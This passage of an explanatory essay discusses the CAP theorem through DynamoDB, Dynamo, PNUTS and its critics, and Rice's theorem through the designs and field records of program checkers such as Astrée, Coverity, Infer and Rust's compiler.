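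### DynamoDB: letting the customer choose

DynamoDB is a database that Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents to other companies. Its "global tables" keep copies in several Regions, AWS's name for separate geographical groups of data centres. Since June 2025, customers have been able to choose between eventual and strong consistency across Regions. AWS's *How DynamoDB global tables work* sets out the differences:

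| | Eventual consistency (the default) | Strong consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DynamoDB confirms a write | Before other Regions have it | After at least one other Region has it |
| A read that asks for the latest value | May miss a recent change from another Region | Always gets the latest value |
| Two Regions change an item at once | The change with the later timestamp replaces the other | A conflicting write fails and the application can retry it |
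| A Region fails | The last few seconds of its writes may be missing elsewhere | No confirmed write is missing |
| Locations | Any number of Regions | Exactly three, all in the US, all in Europe or all in Asia-Pacific |
| Transactions that change several items together | All-or-nothing only in the Region where they start | Not supported |

In DynamoDB's default eventual mode, the bank account with a balance of 100 can pay out more than it holds. Suppose the application tells DynamoDB to approve a withdrawal of 80 only if the balance is at least 80. Each Region checks this condition against its own copy, so two withdrawals made in different Regions at nearly the same moment can both pass. DynamoDB then keeps the version with the later timestamp, and the account shows a balance of 20 after paying out 160. This can happen without a partition if both Regions act before the first change arrives.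 In the strong mode, the second withdrawal would fail, either because it conflicts with the first or because the balance is already 20.

Changes usually reach the other Regions within a second, but AWS's *Best practices for Amazon DynamoDB Global Tables* warns that the delay can grow during a flash sale or a large data import. It recommends a first alarm when the delay stays above three seconds for five minutes, and a critical one when it stays above five seconds for three minutes. The strong mode avoids this risk by adding a trip between Regions to every write. AWS recommends this mode for financial transactions and stock records, where losing a confirmed write is unacceptable.

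In *Amazon DynamoDB global tables with multi-Region strong consistency is now generally available* (2025), AWS advertised the strong mode as making applications "always available". That cannot mean availability in the CAP theorem's sense, because a Region cut off from the other two cannot send a second copy of a write to either of them, and so cannot complete the write. Customers also have to choose a mode early, because they can't change a table's mode after creating it and can set up the strong mode only on an empty table.

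Dynamo, an older database that Amazon built for its own services, kept conflicting versions of an item and let the application merge them. The paper describing it, *Dynamo* (DeCandia, Hastorun, Jampani and colleagues, 2007), gives a rare measurement of how often replicas conflict in practice. Over 24 hours, Amazon's shopping-cart service received exactly one version in 99.94% of requests. The reported shares for two, three and four versions add up to only about 0.001%, which leaves most of the remaining 0.06% unexplained. The extra versions came mainly from several programs writing to the same cart at once, with few caused by failures. A single version can still be out of date, so the count doesn't directly measure how often reads were stale.

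Dynamo's settings also complicate Abadi's table. Each item has *N* replicas, a write waits for *W* of them and a read waits for *R*. If *R* + *W* is greater than *N*, every read includes at least one replica that took part in the latest write, provided that reads and writes use the same *N* machines. DeCandia and colleagues report that a common setting was three replicas with *R* and *W* both equal to two, which is enough for this overlap, whereas Abadi believed that Dynamo's users typically chose smaller numbers for speed. The overlap doesn't guarantee strict consistency, but many of Amazon's teams were giving up less consistency than the table suggests. With *R* and *W* at two, the slowest one in a thousand requests took around 200 milliseconds, roughly ten times the average.

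### Did the theorem guide anyone?

By Brewer's account, the designs came before the theorem. In the mid-1990s his group was building search engines, caches and other large internet services. Revenue and contracts depended on keeping these services running, so the group regularly gave up some consistency, for instance by logging updates and reconciling them later. They first defended this approach by contrasting ACID, the strict guarantees of traditional databases, with a looser style they called BASE. BASE was poorly received, which Brewer attributes to people's love of the ACID guarantees. He then presented the choice as picking two properties out of three, to justify exploring a wider range of designs.

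The trade-off was already decades old. Kleppmann traces it to a 1975 document by Paul Johnson and Robert Thomas on maintaining duplicate databases and to a 1979 IBM report by Bruce Lindsay and colleagues. A 1982 paper by Michael Fischer and Alan Michael had "Sacrificing serializability to attain high availability" in its title (serializability is a strict form of consistency). Kleppmann says people rediscovered the trade-off in the early 2000s because the commercial web had made it important to keep data in many places and always available.

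Dynamo is a good test of the theorem's influence, because Amazon published its design five years after the proof and later databases borrowed from it. DeCandia and colleagues call it "well known" that a database cannot combine strong consistency with high availability when the network may fail, citing the 1979 IBM report and a 1984 paper on replicated databases. They cite neither Brewer's 2000 talk nor the 2002 proof, but they do cite the 1997 paper in which Brewer's group introduced BASE, for the point that databases with ACID guarantees tend to have poor availability. Amazon's designers had therefore learned from the experience behind the theorem. The theorem itself may also have influenced them, since they may have known the proof and preferred to credit earlier work.

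Similarly, Cassandra's designers at Facebook listed trading strong consistency for high availability among their goals in slides about the system. In *Cassandra*, Lakshman and Malik name Coda, Ficus, Bayou and Dynamo as earlier databases and file systems that made this trade. The first three predate Brewer's conjecture.

Yahoo's designers gave more practical reasons. In a passage quoted in *Details on Yahoo's distributed database* (2009), they put scalability, availability and fast responses for users around the world first, and noted that it does little harm if a friend briefly sees someone's old avatar. Abadi considers PNUTS the clearest evidence that the theorem was not the main reason databases became less consistent. By default, PNUTS refused updates during partitions, so its designers would not have given up consistency to stay available during them. Partitions did matter to Yahoo later,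 though. Bailis and Kingsbury quote its developers as finding the original consistency rule too strict when networks or servers failed, and PNUTS gained weaker options that stay available.

The theorem seems to have influenced which designs people considered more than how they built them. Kleppmann, one of its sharpest critics, credits it with "catalyzing the exploration of the design space" of weakly consistent databases. Bailis and Kingsbury write that impossibility results have motivated a wide range of new designs. Brewer had hoped for roughly this effect. But according to Abadi, many designers also wrongly concluded that the theorem restricts a database even when the network is working, so they built databases that were more limited than necessary.

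### The strawman charge against the theorem

Engineers usually measure availability as the percentage of requests that get a successful answer in reasonable time. Gilbert and Lynch's definition has no deadline, so a response after a week would count, as Kleppmann points out. The definition also exempts machines that have failed, so a design could satisfy it by making every machine shut itself down.

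Because the theorem sets no deadline for a response, a replica that has been cut off can wait for the network to recover and then give the correct answer. If every partition eventually ends, which Kleppmann considers realistic, that replica meets both guarantees as defined, so the proof works only if a partition may last forever. But in an endless partition the replicas can never exchange their updates, which makes eventual consistency impossible too. On this reading, the theorem doesn't distinguish loosely consistent databases from strict ones, although people usually cite it to show that the loosely consistent ones can stay available when strict ones cannot.

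Kleppmann first alleged an error in the proof, then softened this to ambiguities in its reasoning in a revised version. He also offered a repair based on a result from the previous section. If delays have no limit, a database that answers every request cannot always be linearizable, even when the network loses no messages. It can still be eventually consistent whenever no messages are lost, which restores the distinction, but he did not find it very interesting and recommended reasoning from the latency bounds instead. Those bounds are also impossibility results, so his complaint is about one formalization, not about using such theorems in design.

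Brooker's objection is more practical. In 2014, he still saw some use for the theorem in teaching, though he thought its popularity had led people to overrate it. By 2024, he thought teachers should no longer start with it. Brooker's *Let’s Consign CAP to the Cabinet of Curiosities* describes a partitioned database with seven clients. Six can reach the majority of replicas and get correct, up-to-date service. The seventh can reach only the minority, where it may read old data but cannot write. This database is unavailable by the theorem's definition, although most engineers would call it available.

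The seventh client can often get full service too. Cloud services use load balancers to pass each request to a working replica. If a partition separates two data centres but users can still reach both over the internet, the service can direct everyone to the majority side. Brooker concludes that the theorem is "nearly irrelevant" to most people who build such services, and that choices such as how many copies to wait for before confirming a write matter far more. Robinson similarly objected in *CAP confusion* (2010) that people mostly spread a system over several machines to improve performance and avoid a single point of failure, and that the theorem does not directly describe either aim.

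Brooker's example doesn't contradict the theorem, as he acknowledges, and it fits the constructive reply to the strawman charge quite well. Gilbert and Lynch require every working machine to answer, while Brooker requires only that every client can reach some machine that answers. Brewer and his colleague Armando Fox defined high availability in nearly the same way in 1999, before anyone had proved the theorem. Under this weaker requirement, a database can stay consistent and available through many partitions, as long as most replicas remain connected and clients can reach them.

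That condition can fail even in a careful design. PagerDuty, a company that alerts engineers when their systems break, kept replicas in two Amazon regions and in a third data centre owned by another company. In April 2013, a connection point shared by two of the three sites developed a fault. Bailis and Kingsbury report that the system lost its majority and was unavailable for 18 minutes.

### Where the theorem still applies

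A load balancer can't help a device that has lost its own connection. Brooker says the CAP theorem matters most for mobile apps, environmental sensors and other connected devices. A phone that loses its signal in a lift has to either accept changes and merge them later, or refuse them until it is back online. Brooker suspects that people who build such systems rarely mention the theorem because this choice is so familiar to them.

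Kleppmann gives the example of a calendar app on a phone. Its owner may go through a tunnel or spend days somewhere without coverage, and still expects to check appointments and add new ones. A strictly consistent calendar would be unusable until the phone reconnected. The app therefore has to work from its own copy, which means two people may book the same meeting room while one is offline. Bayou, a research system from the 1990s, dealt with this by using a different colour for entries that might still change.

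## Deciding which mistakes a program checker may make

A program checker examines other programs for faults, such as a division by zero that would make them crash. No checker can always work out what a program will do, even though it can read the whole program from the start. The CAP theorem, by contrast, depends on missing information, because a replica can't act on a message that hasn't arrived.

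### Rice's theorem and its proof

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless the property is trivial, meaning that every program has it or none does. A property is about what a program computes if programs that give the same results for the same inputs either all have it or all lack it. Examples are "returns 0 when given 0" and, if a crash counts as a kind of result, "crashes on some input". Rice stated the theorem for the set of numbers a program can output, while textbooks now usually state it for the program's result on each input.

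The usual proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. No algorithm solves this for every program. In *Introduction*, the opening notes of a course on program analysis, Kalhauge shows why with a short program. Suppose a procedure always answers the halting question correctly. The program applies this procedure to itself. If the answer is "it halts", the program prints "Running" forever, and if the answer is "it doesn't halt", the program stops at once, so the procedure is wrong either way.

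Now suppose somebody had a checker that could decide, for every program, whether it can crash by dividing by zero. That checker would also solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program *D* and any input *i*.
2. Write a new program *T* that runs *D* on *i*, suppressing any crash inside *D*, and then divides 1 by 0.
3. Give *T* to the checker. *T* reaches the division only if *D* halts on *i*, so *T* crashes in exactly that case.
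4. The checker's answer about *T* therefore settles whether *D* halts on *i*. No algorithm can do that for every *D* and *i*, so the checker can't exist.

Nobody has to run *T* at any point, since the checker only reads it.

The argument works for any non-trivial property. Assume a program that runs forever lacks the property, and pick some program *F* that has it. Let *T* run *D* on *i* and then do whatever *F* does. If *D* halts, *T* computes the same thing as *F*, so it has the property. If *D* runs forever, *T* does too, so it lacks the property. If programs that run forever do have the property, the argument can use its opposite instead, because an algorithm that decides one also decides the other.

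### What the theorem leaves open

Rice concluded that no effective general method exists, but added that there will be "special methods for particular functions". His theorem leaves three large gaps that designers can use.

It doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length or whether it contains a loop. A checker can determine these by reading the text.

Rice's theorem also doesn't cover runs of limited length. A checker can learn whether a program halts on a given input within 1,000 steps by running it for 1,000 steps. A limit on memory can also make a question decidable. Course slides from Harvey Mudd College include the problem of determining whether a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an endless tape for memory, ever uses more than 500 cells of its tape on a given input. An algorithm can do this because a machine that stays within 500 cells has only finitely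 many possible states. It must either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, and a checker can detect both. Some other questions about time and memory are harder. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, note that Andrea Asperti extended Rice's theorem to some properties that depend on how much time or memory a program uses.

Finally, the theorem is about all programs, so a checker may succeed on a restricted class of them if the class is narrow enough. Rice showed that the limit holds even for primitive recursive functions, which are roughly what programs can compute if the number of rounds in each loop is fixed before the loop starts. These programs always halt. To see why the limit still applies to them, take any program *D* and write another that accepts a number *n*, runs *D* for *n* steps, and outputs 7 if *D* has halted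 by then and 0 if it hasn't. The new program always halts, but it outputs 7 for some *n* exactly when *D* halts. So no algorithm can decide, for every program of this kind, whether it ever outputs 7.

### Missed faults, false alarms and "don't know"

Suppose a checker takes any program as input, always finishes, and answers either "safe" or "faulty". By Rice's theorem, it must pass some faulty programs or raise false alarms about some safe ones. The designer can avoid wrong answers by adding a third answer, "don't know", but then somebody has to decide what happens to the programs that receive it. Rejecting a safe one has the same effect as a false alarm, and running any of them risks a fault.

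A sound checker never misses a fault of the kind it looks for, and a complete checker never raises a false alarm. Either property is easy to get alone, even with a useless checker. One that flags every program is sound, and one that flags none is complete.

Cousot (2021) points out in *Abstract interpretation* that automatic proof methods must fail on infinitely many programs. If a checker failed on only a thousand, its designer could add a list of those programs with the right answers, producing the perfect checker that Rice ruled out. There is also no best sound checker. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato show that any sound checker leaves some safe program unproved, and adding that program to a list of exceptions gives a better checker that is still sound. Sound checkers can therefore always be improved, and Rice's theorem doesn't limit how many real-world programs they can handle.

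Authors use "sound" and "complete" in opposite ways. The words come from logic, where a sound system proves only true statements and a complete one proves every true statement, so their meaning for a checker depends on what it is meant to prove. A sound checker misses no faults if it is meant to prove programs safe, and raises no false alarms if it is meant to prove that programs have faults. Kalhauge notes that a sound analysis of one kind can be the same as a complete analysis of the other.

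"False positive" and "false negative" can swap meanings in the same way. Cousot's overview *Abstract Interpretation* calls a false alarm a false positive, while the 2021 lecture calls one a false negative, which makes sense if a positive result means a successful proof of safety. Kalhauge prefers the terms "may" and "must" analysis. A "may" analysis covers everything the program might do, so it can show that something never happens, while a "must" analysis covers only what the program really can do, so it can show that something does happen.

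### A false alarm and a missed crash

Consider a program that takes a whole number *x* between 0 and 10, sets *y* = *x* − *x*, and then computes 10/(*y* + 1). Interval analysis, one of the simplest methods of checking, records only the lowest and highest value each variable can have. It proceeds as follows:

*x* is in [0, 10]

*y* is in [0 − 10, 10 − 0] = [−10, 10]

*y* + 1 is in [−9, 11]

The last interval contains 0, so a sound checker has to warn about a possible division by zero. The warning is a false alarm, because *y* is always 0 and the program always divides by 1. The analysis missed this because it used only the range of *x*, as though the two appearances of *x* could be different numbers.

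A checker could remove this alarm by simplifying *x* − *x* to 0. But if the programmer copies *x* into a variable *z* and then writes *y* = *x* − *z*, the checker has to track how *x* and *z* are related. Octagon analysis does this by recording limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables. After the copy, it records that *x* − *z* ≤ 0 and *z* − *x* ≤ 0, so the difference must be 0 and the checker no longer raises the alarm.

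This precision takes more time and memory. For *n* variables, interval analysis stores 2*n* limits, while octagon analysis may need 2*n*². With 1,000 variables, that means two million limits instead of 2,000, and a change to one variable can affect many of these limits. Polyhedral analysis tracks linear relations among any number of variables, such as *x* + *y* + *z* ≤ 12, but in the worst case the time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of variables.

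Testing leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose another program takes the same *x* and computes 10/(*x* − 7). A tester tries 0, 5 and 10, sees no crash, and passes the program, even though it crashes when *x* is 7. Interval analysis would put *x* − 7 in [−7, 3] and raise an alarm, this time correctly. The tester never raises a false alarm, because every crash in a test is real.

Here the tester could have tried all eleven inputs. If *x* could be any 64-bit number, testing every value at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. The tester also can't fill in the gaps by assuming that nearby inputs behave alike. Rushby's *Introduction to Static Analysis for Assurance* contrasts software with the physical systems on which many engineers gained their experience. Software is discontinuous, so successful tests at 6 and 8 are no evidence about 7.

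### The menu

Rushby presents the consequences of Rice's theorem as five desirable features of a checker, of which a designer can have at most four: it misses no errors, raises no false alarms, runs automatically, copes with programs that use unlimited memory, and always delivers a final result. A designer can give up any one of these, which isn't true of the three items in "pick two of three". The proof also depends on the checker accepting every program and giving its answer before the program runs, and designers can relax those premises too.

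| Premise relaxed | Design | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No false alarms | Over-approximation | Somebody has to investigate alarms about safe code |
| No missed faults | Testing and under-approximation | Finding nothing doesn't show that the program is safe |
| Fully automatic | Annotations or proofs from the programmer | Programmers' time |
| Runs of any length | Checking only the first *n* steps | Later faults go unnoticed |
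| A final result every time | Refining the analysis until it succeeds | It may never finish |
| An answer before the program runs | Guards that act during the run | The program may stop while people are using it |
| Every program | A restricted language | Programmers can't write everything they want |

### Over-approximation

Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the general theory of over-approximation, called abstract interpretation, in 1977. Cousot's lecture depicts each possible run of a program as a path through a space of states, where the faults form a forbidden zone. The exact set of paths is too complicated to compute, so the checker draws a simpler region that contains all of them. If the region stays clear of the forbidden zone, so does every path, and the program is safe. If the region overlaps the zone, the checker must raise an alarm, whether a path enters the zone or only the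 extra part of the region does. The intervals in the example above are such regions.

The number of false alarms the checker raises depends on the shape of the region. Rushby's example is the bug that froze Microsoft's Zune music players on the last day of 2008. To work out the year, the Zune took the number of days since the start of 1980 and ran a loop that subtracted 365 or 366 for each year while more than 365 days remained. On day 366 of a leap year, the loop neither subtracted anything nor stopped. A hasty repair would make it subtract 366 on that day, leaving a day count of zero.

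Suppose a checker must show that the repaired loop never makes the count negative. It could replace exact numbers with three categories: zero, small (1 to 365) and big (366 or more). The loop subtracts at most 366, and only from a big number, so the count can't fall below zero and the proof succeeds. If the categories are instead negative, zero and positive, the proof fails and the checker raises a false alarm, because subtracting one positive number from another can give a negative result.

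Loops cause a further difficulty, because the information a checker must track can grow with every round. In another of Rushby's examples, *z* starts at *n*, and *x* and *y* start at 0. Each round subtracts 1 from *z* and adds 1 to either *x* or *y*. A checker that tracked every possibility separately would have two cases after one round, four after two and eight after three. It can instead look for a weaker statement that is true in all the cases, such as *x* + *y* + *z* = *n*. Researchers call this kind of step widening. It lets the analysis finish but throws away detail that a later proof may need.

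### Under-approximation

Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing is good at showing the presence of bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". In 2020 Peter O'Hearn published incorrectness logic, a method for proving that a program has bugs. *Program analysis* (Bruni and Gori, 2024) compares it with the logic Tony Hoare published in 1969 for proving programs correct.

Both logics make statements about a condition *P* that holds before a piece of code runs and a condition *Q* on the states afterwards. Let *R* be the set of states the code can actually reach from *P*. Treating *Q* as the set of states that satisfy it, the two kinds of statement are:

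Hoare: *R* ⊆ *Q* (every state the code reaches satisfies *Q*)

O'Hearn: *Q* ⊆ *R* (the code can reach every state that satisfies *Q*)

For example, a program might start with *y* at 0 and set *y* to 42 if *x* is even. If *Q* is "*y* is 42 and *x* is even", O'Hearn's statement is true, because the code can reach every such state. Hoare's is false, because an odd *x* leaves *y* at 0. If *Q* is only "*y* is 42", O'Hearn's statement is false too, because *Q* then includes the state where *x* is 1 and *y* is 42, which the code can't reach.

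For the program that computes 10/(*x* − 7), an O'Hearn statement with the result "crashed with *x* = 7" proves that the crash can happen. One such proof is enough to report the fault, whatever the rest of the program does. O'Hearn describes a duality between proving a program correct and proving a fault. A correctness proof can forget details along each path but has to cover every path, while a proof of a fault has to remember the details along a path but can ignore other paths. A checker built on incorrectness logic can therefore skip branches and follow a loop for only a few rounds, which lets it handle large programs quickly, but it will miss faults on the paths it skips.

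O'Hearn also proved that, under a mild technical condition, the logic is complete in the logician's sense, meaning that every true statement of this form has a proof. This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because the result assumes an oracle that can always determine whether one condition implies another, and no algorithm can do that.

### Asking the programmer

Checking a claim about a program is often much easier than finding the right claim. In the loop with *x*, *y* and *z*, the equation *x* + *y* + *z* = *n* appears nowhere in the code, so an automatic checker has to find it. If the programmer writes it down as an annotation, the checker only has to confirm that it holds at the start and that each round preserves it. It holds at the start because 0 + 0 + *n* = *n*, and each round preserves it because *z* loses 1 and either *x* or *y* gains 1. A mistaken annotation can't make an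 unsafe program pass, because the checker would fail to confirm it.

Cousot and colleagues proved that finding a correct claim about a program can be strictly harder than checking a given one when there are infinitely many possible claims. Their example is the claim "this program halts on input 0 within *n* steps". For any given *n*, a checker can test the claim by running the program for *n* steps. But an algorithm that found the smallest correct *n* for every program, or reported that there was none, would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

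### Limiting the run, waiting longer, or adding guards

Bounded model checking examines the first *n* steps of every possible run. Unlike ordinary testing, it covers all inputs, so it would find the crash at *x* = 7. Cousot still classifies it as unsound, because a fault may occur at step *n* + 1.

A designer who wants neither missed faults nor false alarms can let the checker run without a time limit. One method starts with a coarse approximation of the program. When the checker finds an apparent fault, it tests whether the real program can reach that fault. If not, it refines the approximation to exclude the false alarm. The checker continues until it finds a real fault or proves there are none, and it may never do either, according to lecture notes from the University of Oregon.

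The decision can also wait until the program runs. A programming language can test each divisor just before dividing and stop the program if it is zero. Brown University's *Topics in Programming Languages* gives an example from compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Some compilers guess from past runs that a variable will always hold the same type of data, produce fast code on that assumption, and add a guard that checks it. If the guess is wrong, the compiler can switch to slower code. A guard against division by zero often has no such fallback, and if the program is flying an aircraft, stopping it may be as bad as the original fault.

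### Restricting the language

Dhall, a language for writing configuration files, gives an error message if a programmer writes a function that calls itself. OCaml, a general-purpose language, allows such functions, including ones that run forever. Every correctly typed Dhall program halts, so nobody needs a checker to decide whether it does.

Restricting a language can make other questions answerable too. Brown University compares two ways of finding a customer's orders worth more than $100. In SQL, a language for querying databases, the system gets the same answer whether it checks the customer or the amount first. In Python, a programmer can define customer numbers so that comparing them also prints a message, and then changing the order of the checks changes what the program does. Before reordering Python code, a tool has to rule this out, and by Rice's theorem it can't always do so.

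Many general-purpose languages have milder restrictions of this kind. A compiler with strict type rules rejects a program that adds a number to a piece of text, even if that line could never run. In that case the program is harmless, but it breaks a rule about how programs must be written, which a checker can enforce completely.

### The strawman charge

One version of the strawman charge against Rice's theorem rests on the correct observation that real computers have finite memory. A program with *b* bits of memory and no further input has at most 2^*b* possible states. If it is still running after 2^*b* steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will never halt. In principle, a checker can therefore settle the halting problem for any real computer by counting steps.

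Checking every state is impractical for most programs because there are too many. Ten 32-bit integers take up 320 bits, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible states, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. But a program with 20 bits of memory has only about a million states, and a checker can go through them all almost instantly.

Engineers use this by building a small finite model of a system, such as the rules by which two machines exchange messages, and checking every state of the model. The Oregon notes rate this method as automatic, sound and complete. But Cousot warns that these guarantees apply to the model and may not hold for the system itself, and that the model can still have too many states to check.

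So the finite-memory objection defeats the theorem as stated, but a practical limit remains. In *Limitations and Evolution*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, iabervon (2006) gives the example of deciding whether a program has a one-page proof of correctness. An algorithm could decide this by trying every possible page, but such questions are often NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. As with the latency bounds for databases, a designer learns more from how the required time grows than from knowing only that something is impossible.

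The other version of the charge is that nobody needs to check arbitrary programs. iabervon argued that a checker needn't worry much about Rice's theorem, because code should be "obviously correct". In iabervon's view, a program that takes a long analysis to prove safe is already defective, since the next person to edit it will probably break it. Another commenter replied that ordinary code runs into the theorem. iabervon blamed this mostly on checkers that don't support all the kinds of rules programmers rely on, and suggested letting programmers state those rules in annotations.

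This objection works as an argument about what to build, and the design it recommends is already one of the available options. Someone who rejects any program without a short proof of safety has dropped the premise that the checker must handle every program. The theorem still applies to the larger class, so some safe programs fail the test and programmers have to rewrite them. iabervon accepts this, but only if the checker rarely rejects code that people can easily see is safe.

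The policy also depends on the author being willing to rewrite the program. iabervon names two situations where that doesn't help. A compiler looking for ways to speed up code has to produce a working translation, however badly written the original is. A computer deciding whether to run a stranger's program is supposed to accept any program that breaks no rules, even if its safety is hard to prove. The stranger may be an attacker, who would want to write a program that the checker gets wrong.

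## How program checkers built on different choices have performed

Rice's theorem shows that a general checker will go wrong on some programs, but not how often. People who built or used checkers have published figures on this, and the results depended on who had to deal with the alarms as well as on the method of analysis.

### Astrée: missing no faults in flight software

In 2001 a team at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began work on Astrée, a sound checker for programs written in C. It looks for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array or computing a number too large to store. In November 2003 it checked the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines long, in 80 minutes on a PC. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée raised no false alarms, so the run amounted to a proof that none of these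 errors could occur. General-purpose checkers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a 1% rate would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations.

Astrée did better because its makers built it for one family of programs. At each tick of a clock, flight-control software reads its sensors, computes new commands and sends them out. It does not request extra memory as it runs or use functions that call themselves, and Astrée does not handle programs that do. Such software uses many digital filters, which are formulas that smooth a signal using its earlier values. The makers added a method for analyzing these filters, and in one example it shows that the output always stays between −1,327.05 and 1,327.05. Astrée relaxes two premises of Rice's theorem, because it may raise false alarms and does not accept every program.

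The checker needs further tuning for each new program. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe this tuning at Airbus on a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each run took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms.

Many of the alarms came from one small routine used throughout the program. Astrée overestimated the range of the routine's output so much that an input range of a few thousand grew to about a million after one use and reached the largest number the format could hold after the next. The Airbus engineers could not fix this themselves. Astrée's developers found that the checker was simplifying its description of the loop too often, and they added a setting to make it do so half as often, which left 327 alarms.

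Another group of alarms warned of division by zero in a table-lookup routine, which divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. That difference is never zero, but Astrée had lumped all the entries together, much as interval analysis treats the two appearances of *x* in *x* − *x* as different numbers. The engineers marked the place in the code where Astrée should analyse each entry separately, and the total number of alarms fell to 11.

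At least one of those 11 was a real fault. The program checked that two input readings were large enough and then divided by their sum, but the hardware could change the readings between the check and the division. Delmas and Souyris report that an Airbus engineer who was not an expert in program analysis eventually reduced the count to zero.

The engineers had to investigate every alarm, because one alarm can hide another. Astrée treats the program as having stopped after a possible error, so it does not check what could happen if the program kept running with damaged memory.

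École Normale Supérieure describes Astrée as fully automatic, which slightly overstates it, since Airbus had to add settings and markings. But the engineers only had to give hints about where to look for the proof's key claims, not write the claims themselves. They also had to declare the range of every input, so the proof holds only if the sensor readings stay within those ranges.

Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program may make Astrée too imprecise for it, and the supplier then has to adapt the tool. The supplier also needs detailed knowledge of the customer's software. A later version, AstréeA, shows how hard it is to move to a new family of programs. Its target was 1.6 million lines of Airbus software in which several tasks run at once. According to the French research funding agency ANR, AstréeA could analyse all of it after four years but still raised many alarms.

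### Coverity: keeping the customer's trust

Coverity, a company that grew out of academic research, began selling a checker in 2002. By the end of 2009 it had about 700 customers with more than a billion lines of code between them. Its checker was deliberately unsound. It could skip code that caused too many false alarms or was too complicated to analyse, even if that meant skipping a whole file.

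*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey and colleagues, 2010) reports that people begin to ignore a checker when more than about 30% of its reports are false. They then also dismiss real faults that are hard to understand, which makes the checker look even worse. Coverity aimed for less than 20% in its established checks and usually preferred fewer false alarms to more faults found. These thresholds come from one company's experience with customers, not from an experiment. They are percentages of reports, so they can't be compared with École Normale Supérieure's figures, which are percentages of all the operations in a program.

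Coverity could not tune its checker the way Airbus did. In a typical sales trial, its staff ran the checker in the morning on millions of lines of code they had never seen and presented the results that afternoon. If the first three or so reports were false, the customer tended to dismiss the product.

Some "false alarms" were real faults that programmers did not recognize. One programmer insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one place past the end of an array. Experiences like this led Bessey and colleagues to give up their expectation that better technology would eliminate false alarms. The company stopped running some checks because customers could not follow the explanations of the errors. For many years it did not report concurrency errors, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, although its checker could find them fairly easily.

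Customers could also resent improvements to a checker. At one company, Coverity's checker found about 2,400 errors, and programmers fixed half of them. After an upgrade, it reported 3,600. The manager was furious that the team's progress had vanished and that the old version had missed so much. Coverity then tried to keep the change in reported errors below 5% per release. A vendor whose customers track the number of reported errors has reasons to hold back improvements.

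### Infer: reporting faults at the right moment

Facebook's checker Infer looks for crashes, memory errors and other faults in the company's mobile apps and servers. At first it ran overnight on the whole Android app. Infer's developers went through the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 faults to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers believed fewer than 20% of the reports were false, which would have met Coverity's target, but the programmers fixed almost none of the faults.

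The developers then had Infer comment on each code change while other programmers were reviewing it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that after this switch, programmers fixed over 70% of the problems Infer reported, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms had not changed. Programmers explained that an overnight report forced them to drop their current task and recall an old one, and that it often concerned code they had not written. During a review, they were already thinking about the code.

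The comparison was not a controlled experiment, and the first figure rests on a few dozen reports. The reports also covered different faults. During code review, Infer usually reports only faults that the new change introduces, while the overnight lists also included old faults in code that had presumably been working well enough. Leaving those out may explain some of the improvement. Timing still limits the design, because a full analysis can take more than an hour and reviewers need comments within about 20 minutes.

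Facebook used a different compromise for security faults. Its checker Zoncolan analysed more than 100 million lines of code in under half an hour. Security engineers saw every alarm, since they were willing to sort through false ones to find serious faults. Only about a third of the alarm categories ran on ordinary code changes, after the developers had made them precise enough. Over six months, those checks on new changes caught 211 severe faults, while the security engineers' reviews of the full lists of alarms led to 122. Facebook knew of about 11 faults that Zoncolan should have caught and didn't, but there may have been others that nobody noticed.

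### Rust: restricting what programmers can write

Rust is a programming language whose compiler enforces rules about memory. Each piece of data has one owner, which may lend it to other parts of the program. At any time, either many parts may read the data or one part may change it. Programs that obey these rules cannot use memory after freeing it, a common source of security holes in C and C++. The compiler also rejects some harmless programs, which programmers then have to rewrite.

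Operating systems sometimes need operations that Rust's rules forbid, such as direct access to hardware. A programmer can put these in a block marked "unsafe" and take responsibility for them. Most of the compiler's checks still apply there, but it no longer guarantees that the code is free of memory faults.

Google has used Rust for much of the new code in its Android operating system. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory faults fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. Their number fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). In about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, Google had found one potential memory vulnerability, which it caught before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with Google's historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and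 C++.

A rate based on a single fault is uncertain, and people have had less time to find faults in the newer Rust code. But these doubts matter little because the gap is so large. Even if five more such faults were found in the Rust code, its rate would be 1.2 per million lines, still about 800 times lower.

The exemption for unsafe blocks has led to fewer memory vulnerabilities than one might expect. These blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, which should contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities if they were as faulty as C code. Vander Stoep suggests that they contain fewer because programmers review them more carefully and can keep each block small enough to reason about separately.

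The one fault Google found was in an unsafe block of code for reading images. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, places guard areas around large pieces of memory. These would have turned the fault into a crash, so an attacker could not have exploited it. In this case, a check while the program was running made up for a gap in the check done before it ran.

In December 2025, Linux developers recorded the first official vulnerability in the Rust code of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68260 kernel* (2025) traces the fault to an unsafe operation whose author had left a comment explaining why it was safe. The fault let two parts of the program change the same list at once. It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* notes that the developers announced the Rust vulnerability alongside more than 150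 in C code.

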